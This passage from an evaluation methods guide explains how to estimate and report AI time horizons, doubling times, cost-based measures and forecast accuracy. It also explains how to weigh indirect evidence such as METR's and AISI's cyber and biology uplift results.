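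5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the log-odds are zero, which is 2 to the power α/β.
6. To get a confidence interval, METR draws a new data set at random from the real one, allowing repeats, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the horizons form the interval.

METR also gives less weight to each task in a large family, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated tasks.

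A model with a 50% horizon of two hours may consistently succeed on some two-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. METR found that GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A batch of short tasks doesn't count as one long task. A thousand one-hour maths problems still count as one-hour tasks, because people could divide them among themselves.

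### From the 50% horizon to the 80% horizon

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two figures are enough to recover the slope of the curve. An 80% chance of success has log-odds of ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2), or 1.39, and 289 minutes is 3.42 doublings of 27 minutes:

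β = 1.39 ÷ 3.42 ≈ 0.41 log-odds per doubling of task length

With this slope, we can estimate the success rate at any task length. Opus 4.5 has an estimated 71% chance of completing a one-hour task, 43% for an eight-hour task and 28% for a 24-hour task. The decline is gradual, so a model with a five-hour horizon will sometimes fail short tasks and sometimes finish very long ones.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that METR has no data at 95% or 99%. He is right that a model that fails half the time is of little use for unsupervised work, but time horizons at higher success rates are hard to measure. On the curve for Opus 4.5, the 95% horizon would be just under 2 minutes and the 99% horizon about 7 seconds, but these figures depend almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve. METR says that measuring a 99% horizon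 would require many more very short tasks, and that broken tasks could easily distort the result.

The 80% horizon also depends partly on the assumed shape. METR's original method fits a separate slope for each AI model. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed an earlier METR finding that a single slope for all models predicts new results better than separate slopes do. If the shared slope were 0.6, for example, an AI model with the same 50% horizon as Opus 4.5 would have an 80% horizon of 58 minutes, more than double the published 27 minutes. A report that gives an 80% horizon should therefore state whether the evaluator fitted a separate slope for each model.

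### How reliable the human times are

METR believes its human task times are probably too long for an experienced employee, because its contractors come to each task without background knowledge. It compares these contractors to a new hire or a freelancer. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid set of human times and used an expert's value instead.

Leaving out failed attempts has the opposite effect. If three people finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, METR's figure is two hours, though a typical person might need longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (November 2026), found that accounting for failures raised time horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would change time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A published horizon of 12 hours could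 then mean anything from about 5 to 28 hours.

The doubling time was much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because if every human time were twice as long, every model's horizon would also double and the rate of growth would stay the same. Only an error that varies with task length could change the rate. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people, those tasks would look shorter than they should, and progress would look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler could not test for this without more data from METR.

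Witkin's criticism in *Against the METR graph* is harsher. He calls the group of people whom METR timed exceedingly small and biased, and argues that the benchmark provides almost no information about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. The robustness check partly addresses the first point, since a biased group affects the horizons more than the trend. It can't address his complaint that the tasks are unrealistic, because that complaint is about the kind of work METR tests rather than how long the work takes.

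### Few long tasks and a mistake in the fit

METR had too few long tasks well before it tested GPT-5.6 Sol. When it expanded its suite in January, it increased the number of tasks that take people 8 hours or more from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). Even with the larger suite, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours with a range of 5 to 66 hours. The low end of that range is below the estimate of roughly 6 hours for GPT-5.2, the previous leader. Lee reported that METR's David Rein warned readers to take the noise in the Opus 4.6 estimate seriously.

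On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its *regularization*, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, according to METR's research note of that month. Too strong a penalty makes the curve too flat, and for a model that passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. This probably explains why the newest models' estimates changed most. A 20% change is small compared with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, but the mistake inflated several models' horizons at once, so averaging them does not remove the error. An author comparing horizons from February and April 2026 should take both from the corrected table.

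### When ten times longer is not ten times harder

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount, whether from 2 minutes to 4 or from 4 hours to 8. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption in October 2026 with METR's results for 26 AI models. They changed the equation to:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

The function f is a *spline*, a smooth curve that can bend to fit the data, constrained so that it never falls. All the models share the same f, so it converts human time into difficulty for AI. In a second version, each task also has its own hidden difficulty, as in item response theory. Two ten-minute tasks can then differ in difficulty, though tasks from the same family tend to be similar.

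The fitted curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's chart. For example, if difficulty rose by 0.1 log-odds per doubling of task time in the flat region and by 0.4 above it, moving from 3 to 30 minutes would take a gain in ability of 0.33 log-odds, and moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take 1.33, four times as much.

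The second version also accounts for correlation between repeated runs. In METR's data, all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome 83% of the time, while the equation that treats runs as independent predicts about 60%.

The statisticians tested the new curves by fitting them to four-fifths of the task families and predicting results for the rest, repeating this until every family had been held out. Both versions did better than the straight line on all twelve measures of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which date from around the time of GPT-4. The three curves nearly coincided for the strongest models, so the reanalysis matters more for the history of the trend than for current estimates.

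Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that METR's time horizons have grown exponentially. But when they rescaled their ability estimates to fit METR's chart, the results were almost identical to METR's points, and closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own new time horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability with somewhat misleading labels in minutes and hours.

They also warn that the relationship could bend again for tasks longer than a day, and that checks based on a straight line would not reveal the bend. For some kinds of work, human time is a poor guide to how hard a task is for AI, whatever the task's length. METR found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding, and other researchers found the same across a wide range of paid work. Before converting scores to hours in a new field, an evaluator should check that tasks that take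 people longer are also harder for AI.

### METR's November 2026 update

On 20 November METR published results from a new set of tests. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on work that could speed up AI research. The full title includes the claim that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America, which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added open-ended tasks and much longer ones.

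*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports, citing The Information, that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task they can finish doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Because these figures are second-hand, an author should confirm them in METR's post before using them. METR considered its earlier task suite unreliable beyond 16 hours, and a work week is more than double that.

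The longest tasks need the closest checking, because timing several people on a week of work is expensive. An evaluator who estimates those times instead may be measuring models against guesses. The post by Kinniment and colleagues has a section on robustness checks, an appendix on baselines and difficulty estimates, and another on time horizon diagnostics. A report author should use these to check how many long tasks people actually completed and whether the models' success rate still falls steadily as tasks get longer.

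The models did worse on the tests that required judgement. In one, they designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers found none of the designs useful. In another, they did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America does not give the number of designs, so the first result is hard to interpret. The upper limit of the Wilson interval for the success rate would be 43% if there were 5 designs and 4% if there were 100.

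The difference probably comes partly from training. In coding and mathematics, a program can check answers, so developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. This training is much harder when success is ill-defined or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher who studies agent reliability, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work.

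### Shorter horizons inside AI companies

The strongest challenge to these long horizons uses data from the companies' own work. Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* (November 2026) argues that benchmark charts badly mislead readers about what AI can do at work. Naam puts the 80% horizon at around 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI. OpenAI's own figure is lower, but Naam raised it to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools.

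Naam compares these figures with projected benchmark horizons of about 6 hours for Google and 9 hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long. He derived those horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from METR measurements, using a rule of thumb that five index points correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. The METR chart that he reproduces ends at 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 27 times Google's figure and 15 times OpenAI's. The gap based on that measured horizon is still large, but for OpenAI it is less than half the gap Naam reports.

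OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives success rates for tasks of two lengths. The first two rows of this table are OpenAI's figures. The last two come from fitting METR's equation to them, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical lengths:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
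| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two points are too few to test whether the equation fits, and the 80% horizons are very rough because they are far shorter than the shortest tasks in the table. Still, the October value is consistent with Naam's adjusted 16 minutes, and the slope of 0.46 is close to the 0.41 for Opus 4.5 on METR's tasks.

Naam bases his claim that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing quickly on the 80% horizon between June and October. In the table's rough fit, that horizon rose by only about 30% from March to October, while the 50% horizon rose 2.6-fold. A benchmark horizon that doubles every four months would have grown 3.4-fold in the same time. Progress in OpenAI's data was therefore somewhat slower than on the benchmark at the 50% level, and much slower only at the 80% level.

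The best explanation for the gap is that the two sides measure human time differently. METR times people who are new to a project, while a company's researchers know their own code and finish the same work much faster. Naam accepts that this could account for a factor of up to ten. Dividing his projected horizons by ten would still leave benchmarks ahead by a factor of 3.3 at OpenAI and 4.1 at Google. He is right that this doesn't close the gap, but the difference in timing would explain most of it if the full factor of ten applies.

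Success also depends partly on the kind of work. At OpenAI, agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run models for users. If researchers give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, the average success rate will rise more slowly than ability. The human times in OpenAI's data are estimates, and the company is measuring its own product.

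The remainder probably reflects a real limit on what agents can do. METR itself reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Naam's evidence is therefore a good reason not to present a benchmark horizon as the length of job a company can hand to an agent. It is a weaker objection to using the horizon for cyberattacks, where the attacker often has a clear goal and can check whether an exploit worked.

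### When cost is the better measure

A time horizon depends on how long people take and ignores what the agent costs. A 12-hour horizon is the same whether the agent spends $5 on each task or $5,000. A July 2026 post by METR sets out alternatives, all based on two curves that show how the scores of an agent and of a person rise with spending. Four of its measures suit questions that policymakers often ask:

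| Question | Measure | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| How well can the agent do at best? | Score where the curve levels off | The score keeps rising |
| How long a task can it usually finish? | Time horizon | Long tasks are scarce, or length does not predict difficulty |
| Up to what budget does an agent match or beat a person? | *Expenditure horizon*, the largest equal budget at which it does so | The agent wins at every budget, or the two curves have similar slopes |
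| How much cheaper is the agent for a fixed standard of work? | *Human-relative cost*, the person's cost divided by the agent's | The agent never reaches the standard |

The expenditure horizon suits open-ended improvement, which has no natural end point. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that six AI models, each given up to $10,000 per run, reached expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models were noise.

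The estimate of human effort in this comparison is uncertain. METR interviewed two contributors and asked a language model to estimate the effort behind earlier improvements. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. If an agent gains 1% for its first $1,000 and then makes no further progress, its expenditure horizon is $2,500, because a person with that budget would match it. If people need only 8 hours for each 1%, the horizon halves to $1,250, even though the agent's performance is the same.

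Once agents do better than people at every budget, the expenditure horizon has no finite value, but the human-relative cost can still be calculated. It can also make cyber range results easier to understand. AISI estimates that The Last Ones would take an expert 20 hours, which comes to $3,000 at $150 an hour. An agent that succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at $80 each costs about $267 per success, so the human cost is about 11 times the agent's. With only ten attempts, the Wilson interval for the success rate is 11% to 60%, which gives a ratio between 4 and 23. The ratio also depends on the 20-hour estimate and on an hourly rate that METR chose for AI research, not for hacking, so a report should state the estimate and the rate next to the ratio.

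## Estimating the rate of progress and correcting it

A time horizon of 12 hours describes one model at one date. Ministers also ask how fast such figures are rising, so they can judge how long they have to prepare. Evaluators usually estimate this by fitting a line through the results of successive models and reporting its slope as a *doubling time*, the time the measured quantity takes to double.

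### Fitting the line

For time horizons, the usual equation is:

log₂(horizon) = a + b × date

Here b is the number of doublings per unit of time, so the doubling time is 1 ÷ b. The logarithm turns steady exponential growth into a straight line. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. METR also tried a hyperbolic curve and a straight line through the raw hours, but the exponential fitted much better.

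Four models that set records in 2025 are enough to show the calculation. The horizons come from METR's January 2026 table:

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | log₂ of minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 60 minutes | 5.91 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 121 minutes | 6.92 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 214 minutes | 7.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 320 minutes | 8.32 |

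Least squares gives a slope of 0.0083 doublings a day, or a doubling time of 120 days. Without Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the doubling time would be 158 days. The first figure implies an eightfold increase over a year and the second a fivefold one. A trend fitted to so few models therefore needs a wide margin of error.

The evaluator also has to decide which models to include in the trend line. The usual rule keeps only models that beat every earlier one, which favours models that scored too high by chance over those that scored too low. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks its conclusions against three alternatives. One uses the main numbered releases of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. Another takes the best score available on each day, and the last draws a straight line between records so that a burst of releases doesn't look like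 faster progress. None of these methods can correct for models that nobody tested, and METR warns readers not to treat its chart as a complete record of the most capable models.

A claim about the speed of progress also depends on the scale used to measure capability. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that words like "exponential" make sense only on a scale where each unit always represents the same improvement, and that no measure of AI capability has such a scale. Time horizons illustrate the problem, because Nguyen and Fithian found little difference in difficulty between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Horizons grew from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 to an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so part of that rapid growth may come from the scale.

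### The start date

In January 2026 METR calculated doubling times from three start dates, using its old task suite and its new one. The right-hand column shows the new estimates as growth per year.

| Models released since | Old suite | New suite | Growth per year, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

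Changing only the start date lowers the estimate from 196 days to 89. A later start describes recent progress better, because a longer period averages over any change of pace, but it leaves fewer models to base the estimate on. METR gives a range of 107 to 161 days for its estimate since 2023 but no margin of error for the 89 days. A later calculation on Poleg's website, using METR's results for 26 models up to April 2026, gives 188 days for the whole period and 129 since 2023.

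An evaluator who tries several start dates and reports the fastest growth will exaggerate the rate of progress. It is better to choose the start date for a reason that doesn't depend on the fitted slope, such as a known change in how developers train models, and to report the growth rate from at least one other start date as well.

### How uncertain points affect the slope

Errors in the horizons of the first and last models affect the estimated doubling time most. In the four-model example, METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes. If its true horizon were 170 minutes and the other three stayed the same, the doubling time would be 192 days. If it were 729 minutes, the doubling time would be 81 days. GPT-5 is near the middle of the line, so lowering its horizon to 117 minutes, the bottom of its range, only increases the doubling time from 120 days to 134.

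An evaluator can get an interval for the slope by resampling the data, as METR does for a single horizon, and refitting the trend line each time. Each repetition should use the same resampled tasks for every model, so that an unusually easy set raises all the horizons together and hardly changes the slope. Drawing tasks separately for each model would treat this shared error as several independent ones.

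This interval does not include the uncertainty from the choice of models. A simple check is to leave out one model at a time and refit, as AISI did with its cyber trend.

### How AISI's cyber estimate changed

The AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 used a November estimate that put the doubling time for cyber tasks at roughly eight months. The main text calls this an "estimated upper bound", meaning that progress was at least that fast, but the executive summary leaves out the qualification. The summary also opens by saying that performance in some areas doubles every eight months, although the estimate was for the length of the tasks, not the success rate.

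In February 2026 AISI estimated internally that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem step by step before answering. AISI published this estimate in May. By then, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had performed well above both this trend and the one AISI had estimated earlier. AISI did not publish a third doubling time because it could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or part of a faster trend.

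The difference between the first two estimates is large enough to change plans:

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | Time to go from 1 hour to 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 2.8-fold | 8-fold | 43 months |
| 4.7 months | 5.9-fold | 34-fold | 25 months |

A department that used the December report to plan for week-long autonomous attacks would have allowed itself a year and a half too much.

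AISI calls the change from 8 months to 4.7 an acceleration, but new models are only one possible cause. The Trends Report covers growth since early 2023, while the February estimate starts in late 2024, and METR's figures show how much a later start can shorten a doubling time. The human times may also have changed, because the Trends Report relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take, whereas by May AISI had timed people on over a third of them. The reliability level is not the cause, because the November estimate was 8 months at both 50% and 80%. To isolate the effect of new models, AISI would have to fit the old and new data from the same start date with the same human times.

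The faster estimate doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the pre-Mythos doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Even this narrow range means that yearly growth could be anywhere from 5.3-fold to 7.6-fold.

By May AISI's suite was also close to its limit. It had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest was 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the cap. Because the models almost never failed the long tasks, AISI could tell that they were above the trend but not how far above. A better model would get nearly the same score, so progress measured on a saturated suite can seem to stop just after it seemed to leap. AISI later found that the trend is steeper at larger token budgets, which suggests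 that the cap also lowered the measured growth.

AISI supports its estimate with a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* attributes this figure to METR, but AISI calculated it from METR's data, using the 80% horizon and models from o1-preview onwards. METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was 89 days, or 2.9 months, at the 50% horizon. Both data sources show rapid growth, but how closely they agree depends on which METR trend the author uses.

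### A jump or a steeper trend

A single straight line can't show acceleration, so evaluators compare it with curves that bend. Epoch AI fitted eight candidate curves to each of four measures of capability, ranging from a constant rate of progress to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. It fitted each curve to the early models, tested its predictions for later ones, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Testing on later models matters because a curve with more adjustable parts nearly always fits past data better, even when it predicts badly. Before comparing the curves, Epoch AI chose predictions up to six months ahead as its main test.

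The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), METR's 50% time horizon and an index of mathematics tests all showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. Two separate lines gave the best predictions, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast. Several smoothly accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

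The fourth measure, from the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Its data covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, which is too little to detect anything but a large change. WeirdML also gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, which is unlike the work that developers have recently trained models to do. Acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, may therefore not extend to other work.

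In a separate analysis with data up to December 2025, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than the earlier pace of about 8 points a year. Suppose a new model scores 6 points above the old trend line. The frontier should rise another 4 points in the next six months if this is a one-off jump, or 7.5 if the slope has changed. That difference of 3.5 points is only slightly larger than the published interval for a single model such as o1, which is nearly 3 points wide. One or two new models would therefore hardly be enough to distinguish the two cases, and AISI had only two when it wrote in May.

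Data from inside a company can add points to the trend sooner. METR studied Anthropic, including its unreleased models, for 11 weeks in 2026. Since October 2025, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but he thinks the unreleased models rule that out. Including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier rate.

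METR is less certain than the narrower interval suggests. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thinks the true acceleration could be between 1.3 and 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Outsiders also have to take much of METR's judgement on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

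Epoch AI's "90% faster" and METR's "1.9 times" measure different changes, although the figures match. METR's comparison period runs from March 2024 to October 2025, almost all of it after Epoch AI's break in April 2024. Multiplying the two to claim a nearly fourfold acceleration would also be wrong, because one describes the whole frontier and the other describes a single company's models on a different index.

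### Forecasts that a reader can score

AISI says that its fitted curve is not a prediction, but readers will still use a doubling time as one, because they mainly want it for planning. An author can make the report more useful and easier to correct by adding a few forecasts, each with a date, a probability and a named source that will settle it. For example, the author could write "There is a 70% chance that METR will publish an 80% horizon above 8 hours by 30 June 2027, on its November 2026 task suite" rather than "Progress is likely to continue", which is too vague to turn out wrong.

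The *Brier score* measures how good such probabilities were. It is the average of (probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Here is an invented example:

| Forecast | Probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| An open model completes a named cyber range by June | 90% | Happened | 0.01 |
| A model passes every long task in the suite by June | 70% | Did not happen | 0.49 |
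| The doubling time falls below three months by June | 20% | Did not happen | 0.04 |

The average score is 0.18. Zero is perfect, and someone who answered 50% to everything would score 0.25. The score is most informative when compared with another forecaster's score on the same questions, because everyone scores well on easy questions.

Forecasts of quantities need ranges, which the author can check by *interval coverage*. If a report gives ten 80% intervals, about eight should contain the actual value. Seven would be unremarkable, since a well-calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer about 32% of the time. The chance of five or fewer is only 3%, so that result would suggest the intervals were too narrow. These percentages assume that the forecasts are independent. Ten forecasts from one trend line may all fail together when the trend breaks, so they provide less evidence than ten forecasts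 about different subjects. The author should also report the widths of the intervals, because a range from one minute to one year would nearly always contain the right answer.

Forecasts can quickly become outdated. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the best 80% horizon by the end of 2026. By May, the best value had already reached 3 hours 6 minutes, and the forecast was only 10% higher. If the horizon doubled every four months, it would reach the forecast in about two weeks.

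The forecast was probably too low, but its score depends on which measurement is used. The METR chart that Naam reproduced in November ends at 4 hours. METR has also changed its task suite, and the only figure at hand for GPT-6 Astra is a second-hand one from Faisal, of about a work week. If that means a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and success falls with task length as it did for Claude Opus 4.5, Astra's 80% horizon would be about 3.7 hours. The forecast should name the version of the chart it uses, because a question written for one version can be impossible to settle with the next.

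A median also can't get a good Brier score, because it implies a 50% chance that the value will be higher, and a 50% forecast scores 0.25 whatever happens. Panels should therefore give several percentiles.

Forecasts of acceleration have also done badly. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to thezvi, who adds that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration. Greenblatt's range lies below METR's 95% interval for Anthropic and just touches the wider range. His forecast was probably too low, but he may have meant only the speedup caused by AI, whereas METR's figure covers all causes.

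### Change logs and reruns

When an estimate changes, readers need the old value, the new value and the cause. METR keeps a dated list of updates on its time-horizon page, which includes its March correction and the May notice about measurements above 16 hours. The entry for the correction says that a mistake affected the measurements, but not by how much. A fuller log of the changes in METR's and AISI's estimates would look like this:

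| Date | Estimate | Old value | New value | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | METR, doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | New task suite and fewer models |
| February 2026, public in May | AISI, cyber doubling time | 8 months | 4.7 months | New models and a later start date; possibly new human times |
| March 2026 | METR, recent models' horizons | As published | Up to 20% lower | Mistake in the fit |
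| May 2026 | AISI, cyber doubling time | 4.7 months | No new value | Two models above the trend; suite near its limit |

No new model caused METR's January change, but without the last column, readers could mistake it for news about AI. Between the November 2023 version of GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon doubled 5.1 times on the old suite and 6.5 times on the new one. The line became steeper because the estimate for GPT-4 fell by 57% and the one for Opus 4.5 rose by 11%.

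METR could identify the cause because it reran old models. It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models from the old suite. Some of the others were no longer available, needed a different scaffold or had been too far from the frontier to affect the trend. METR had also moved to new testing software, so it ran five models on the old tasks in both systems. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, and the estimate for o3 fell from 94 to 78. METR concluded that the software explained only a small share of the overall change. An evaluator who can rerun only a few models should include some from both ends of the trend.

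### Triggers for an early update

AISI's February estimate remained internal for about three months, while the published doubling time was still eight months. An institute can avoid such delays by deciding in advance what will lead to an update before the next regular edition. For a report like AISI's, suitable triggers might be:

- Two successive leading models score above the trend's 95% prediction interval.
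- A new estimate changes the growth expected over the next year by more than half.
- A model succeeds in more than 90% of attempts at the longest tasks.
- A mistake changes a figure in the summary.

The February estimate would have met the second condition, and Mythos Preview alone would have met the third. A prediction interval covers both the scatter of models around the trend line and uncertainty about the line itself, so it is wider than the band most charts show. Requiring two models makes false alarms less likely. If ten models a year follow the old trend and their errors are independent, there is a 22% chance that at least one will exceed the interval by luck, but less than a 1% chance that two in a row will.

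A trigger also needs a rule for deciding whether it has been met. Anthropic, for example, had an early-warning threshold for automated AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models as of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. An institute that sets a trigger should therefore name the measurement and the person who will rule on it, and say whether a plausible crossing is enough. A plausible crossing should be enough for an early update, because publishing one too soon does much less harm than leaving ministers to plan on an old rate.

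## Weighing unlike evidence about one risk

No single measurement could settle whether Anthropic's models had crossed that early-warning threshold. METR had benchmark scores, staff surveys, interviews and company records, but none of them measured the risk itself. Someone reporting on biological weapons or cyberattacks usually has similarly indirect evidence, such as question scores, results from agentic tasks, and perhaps a human experiment and an incident report or two.

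Averaging such results would be a mistake even if they shared a scale, because some measure the harm more directly than others. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed all the test cases but very rarely passed human review. If, for example, 60% of the code passed the tests and 10% passed review, a manager who wants usable code should go by the 10%, because the 35% average would overstate how much of the code is usable.

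Incident reports are the most direct evidence of harm because they describe something that happened, but they rarely include the total number of runs. METR's list of risk assessments includes an August 2026 investigation into a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face. Such an incident proves that agents can cause trouble outside a test. It doesn't give a rate, because nobody has counted the runs in which nothing went wrong, and some victims may never notice or report an attack.

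### A procedure for weighing the results

1. Write out the steps between the AI system and the harm, including those that need people, materials or practice.
2. Place each result at the step it measures, and leave a visible gap where there is no evidence.
3. Rate each result twice. *Quality* is how far the study can be trusted on its own terms. *Directness* is how closely its people, models and outcome match those in the claim.
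4. Look for flaws that several results share. Five written tests with the same language model as grader may be worth little more than one.
5. State the judgement, and name the result that would change it.

Quality and directness need separate ratings because evidence is often strong on one and weak on the other. A set of 280 questions can give a precise score but little information about laboratory work, while a single incident is direct evidence but doesn't establish a rate. If a harm requires every step in a chain, one very difficult step can prevent it, even when results at the other steps are strong.

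### Three biology results that seem to conflict

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the best models score almost 90% higher than human experts at troubleshooting experiments, which works out to about 83% against the experts' 44%. In AISI's uplift study, AI gave non-experts 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol. A reader who saw only these two results would expect novices with AI to do much better in a laboratory.

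Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, directly tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that model the stages of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three tasks that formed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

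| Result | Comparison | Step | Quality | Directness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost 90% above experts at troubleshooting | Models against experts, on written questions | Giving advice | Many questions, but language models graded the answers | Low, because no novice took part |
| 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol (2.8 to 7.9) | Non-experts with and without AI | Planning on paper | Wide interval, but clearly above 1 | Medium |
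| 5.2% against 6.6% | Novices with and without AI, in a laboratory | Doing the work | Preregistered and blinded, but only nine successes | High for mid-2025 models, lower for newer ones |

All three can be true. The troubleshooting score measures how well a model answers when somebody asks the right question. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may fail to spot a wrong answer. In their trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph, although AISI had found that models outperformed experts at image-based troubleshooting by mid-2025. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

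AI's advantage can also shrink as people get more time. Suppose that 20% of the internet group and 54% of the AI group could write a feasible protocol at the first attempt, in line with AISI's odds. After eight weeks of trying, the shares might be 80% and 95%. If 8% of the people with a feasible protocol then completed the laboratory work, 6.4% of the internet group and 7.6% of the AI group would succeed. With these invented numbers, a large initial gain in writing protocols leads to about one extra laboratory success in a group of 77.

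The sources also disagree about whether novices who interact more with a model are more likely to succeed, and this disagreement is harder to judge. In AISI's internal laboratory studies, they were. Hong and colleagues found no clear link on the one task they could analyse, but their estimate (odds ratio 1.39, interval 0.71 to 2.73) is imprecise enough to be compatible with a substantial link. Even a firm link would be weak evidence that AI helped, because persistent people probably ask more questions and also succeed more often. Comparing randomly assigned groups avoids this problem.

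### What the trial had the power to detect

The *power* of a trial is its chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a real difference of a given size exists. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to succeed, and recruited enough people for 90% power. Far fewer succeeded, so the trial had much less power than planned. The table uses the 6.6% success rate without AI as its baseline. The power figures for a doubling and a tripling of that rate are from Hong and colleagues, and the last figure is a rough calculation.

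| True increase in the odds of success | Success rate with AI | Expected successes among 77 people | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12% | 10 | 36% |
| 3-fold | 17% | 13 | 73% |
| 4.7-fold | 25% | 19 | Over 90% |

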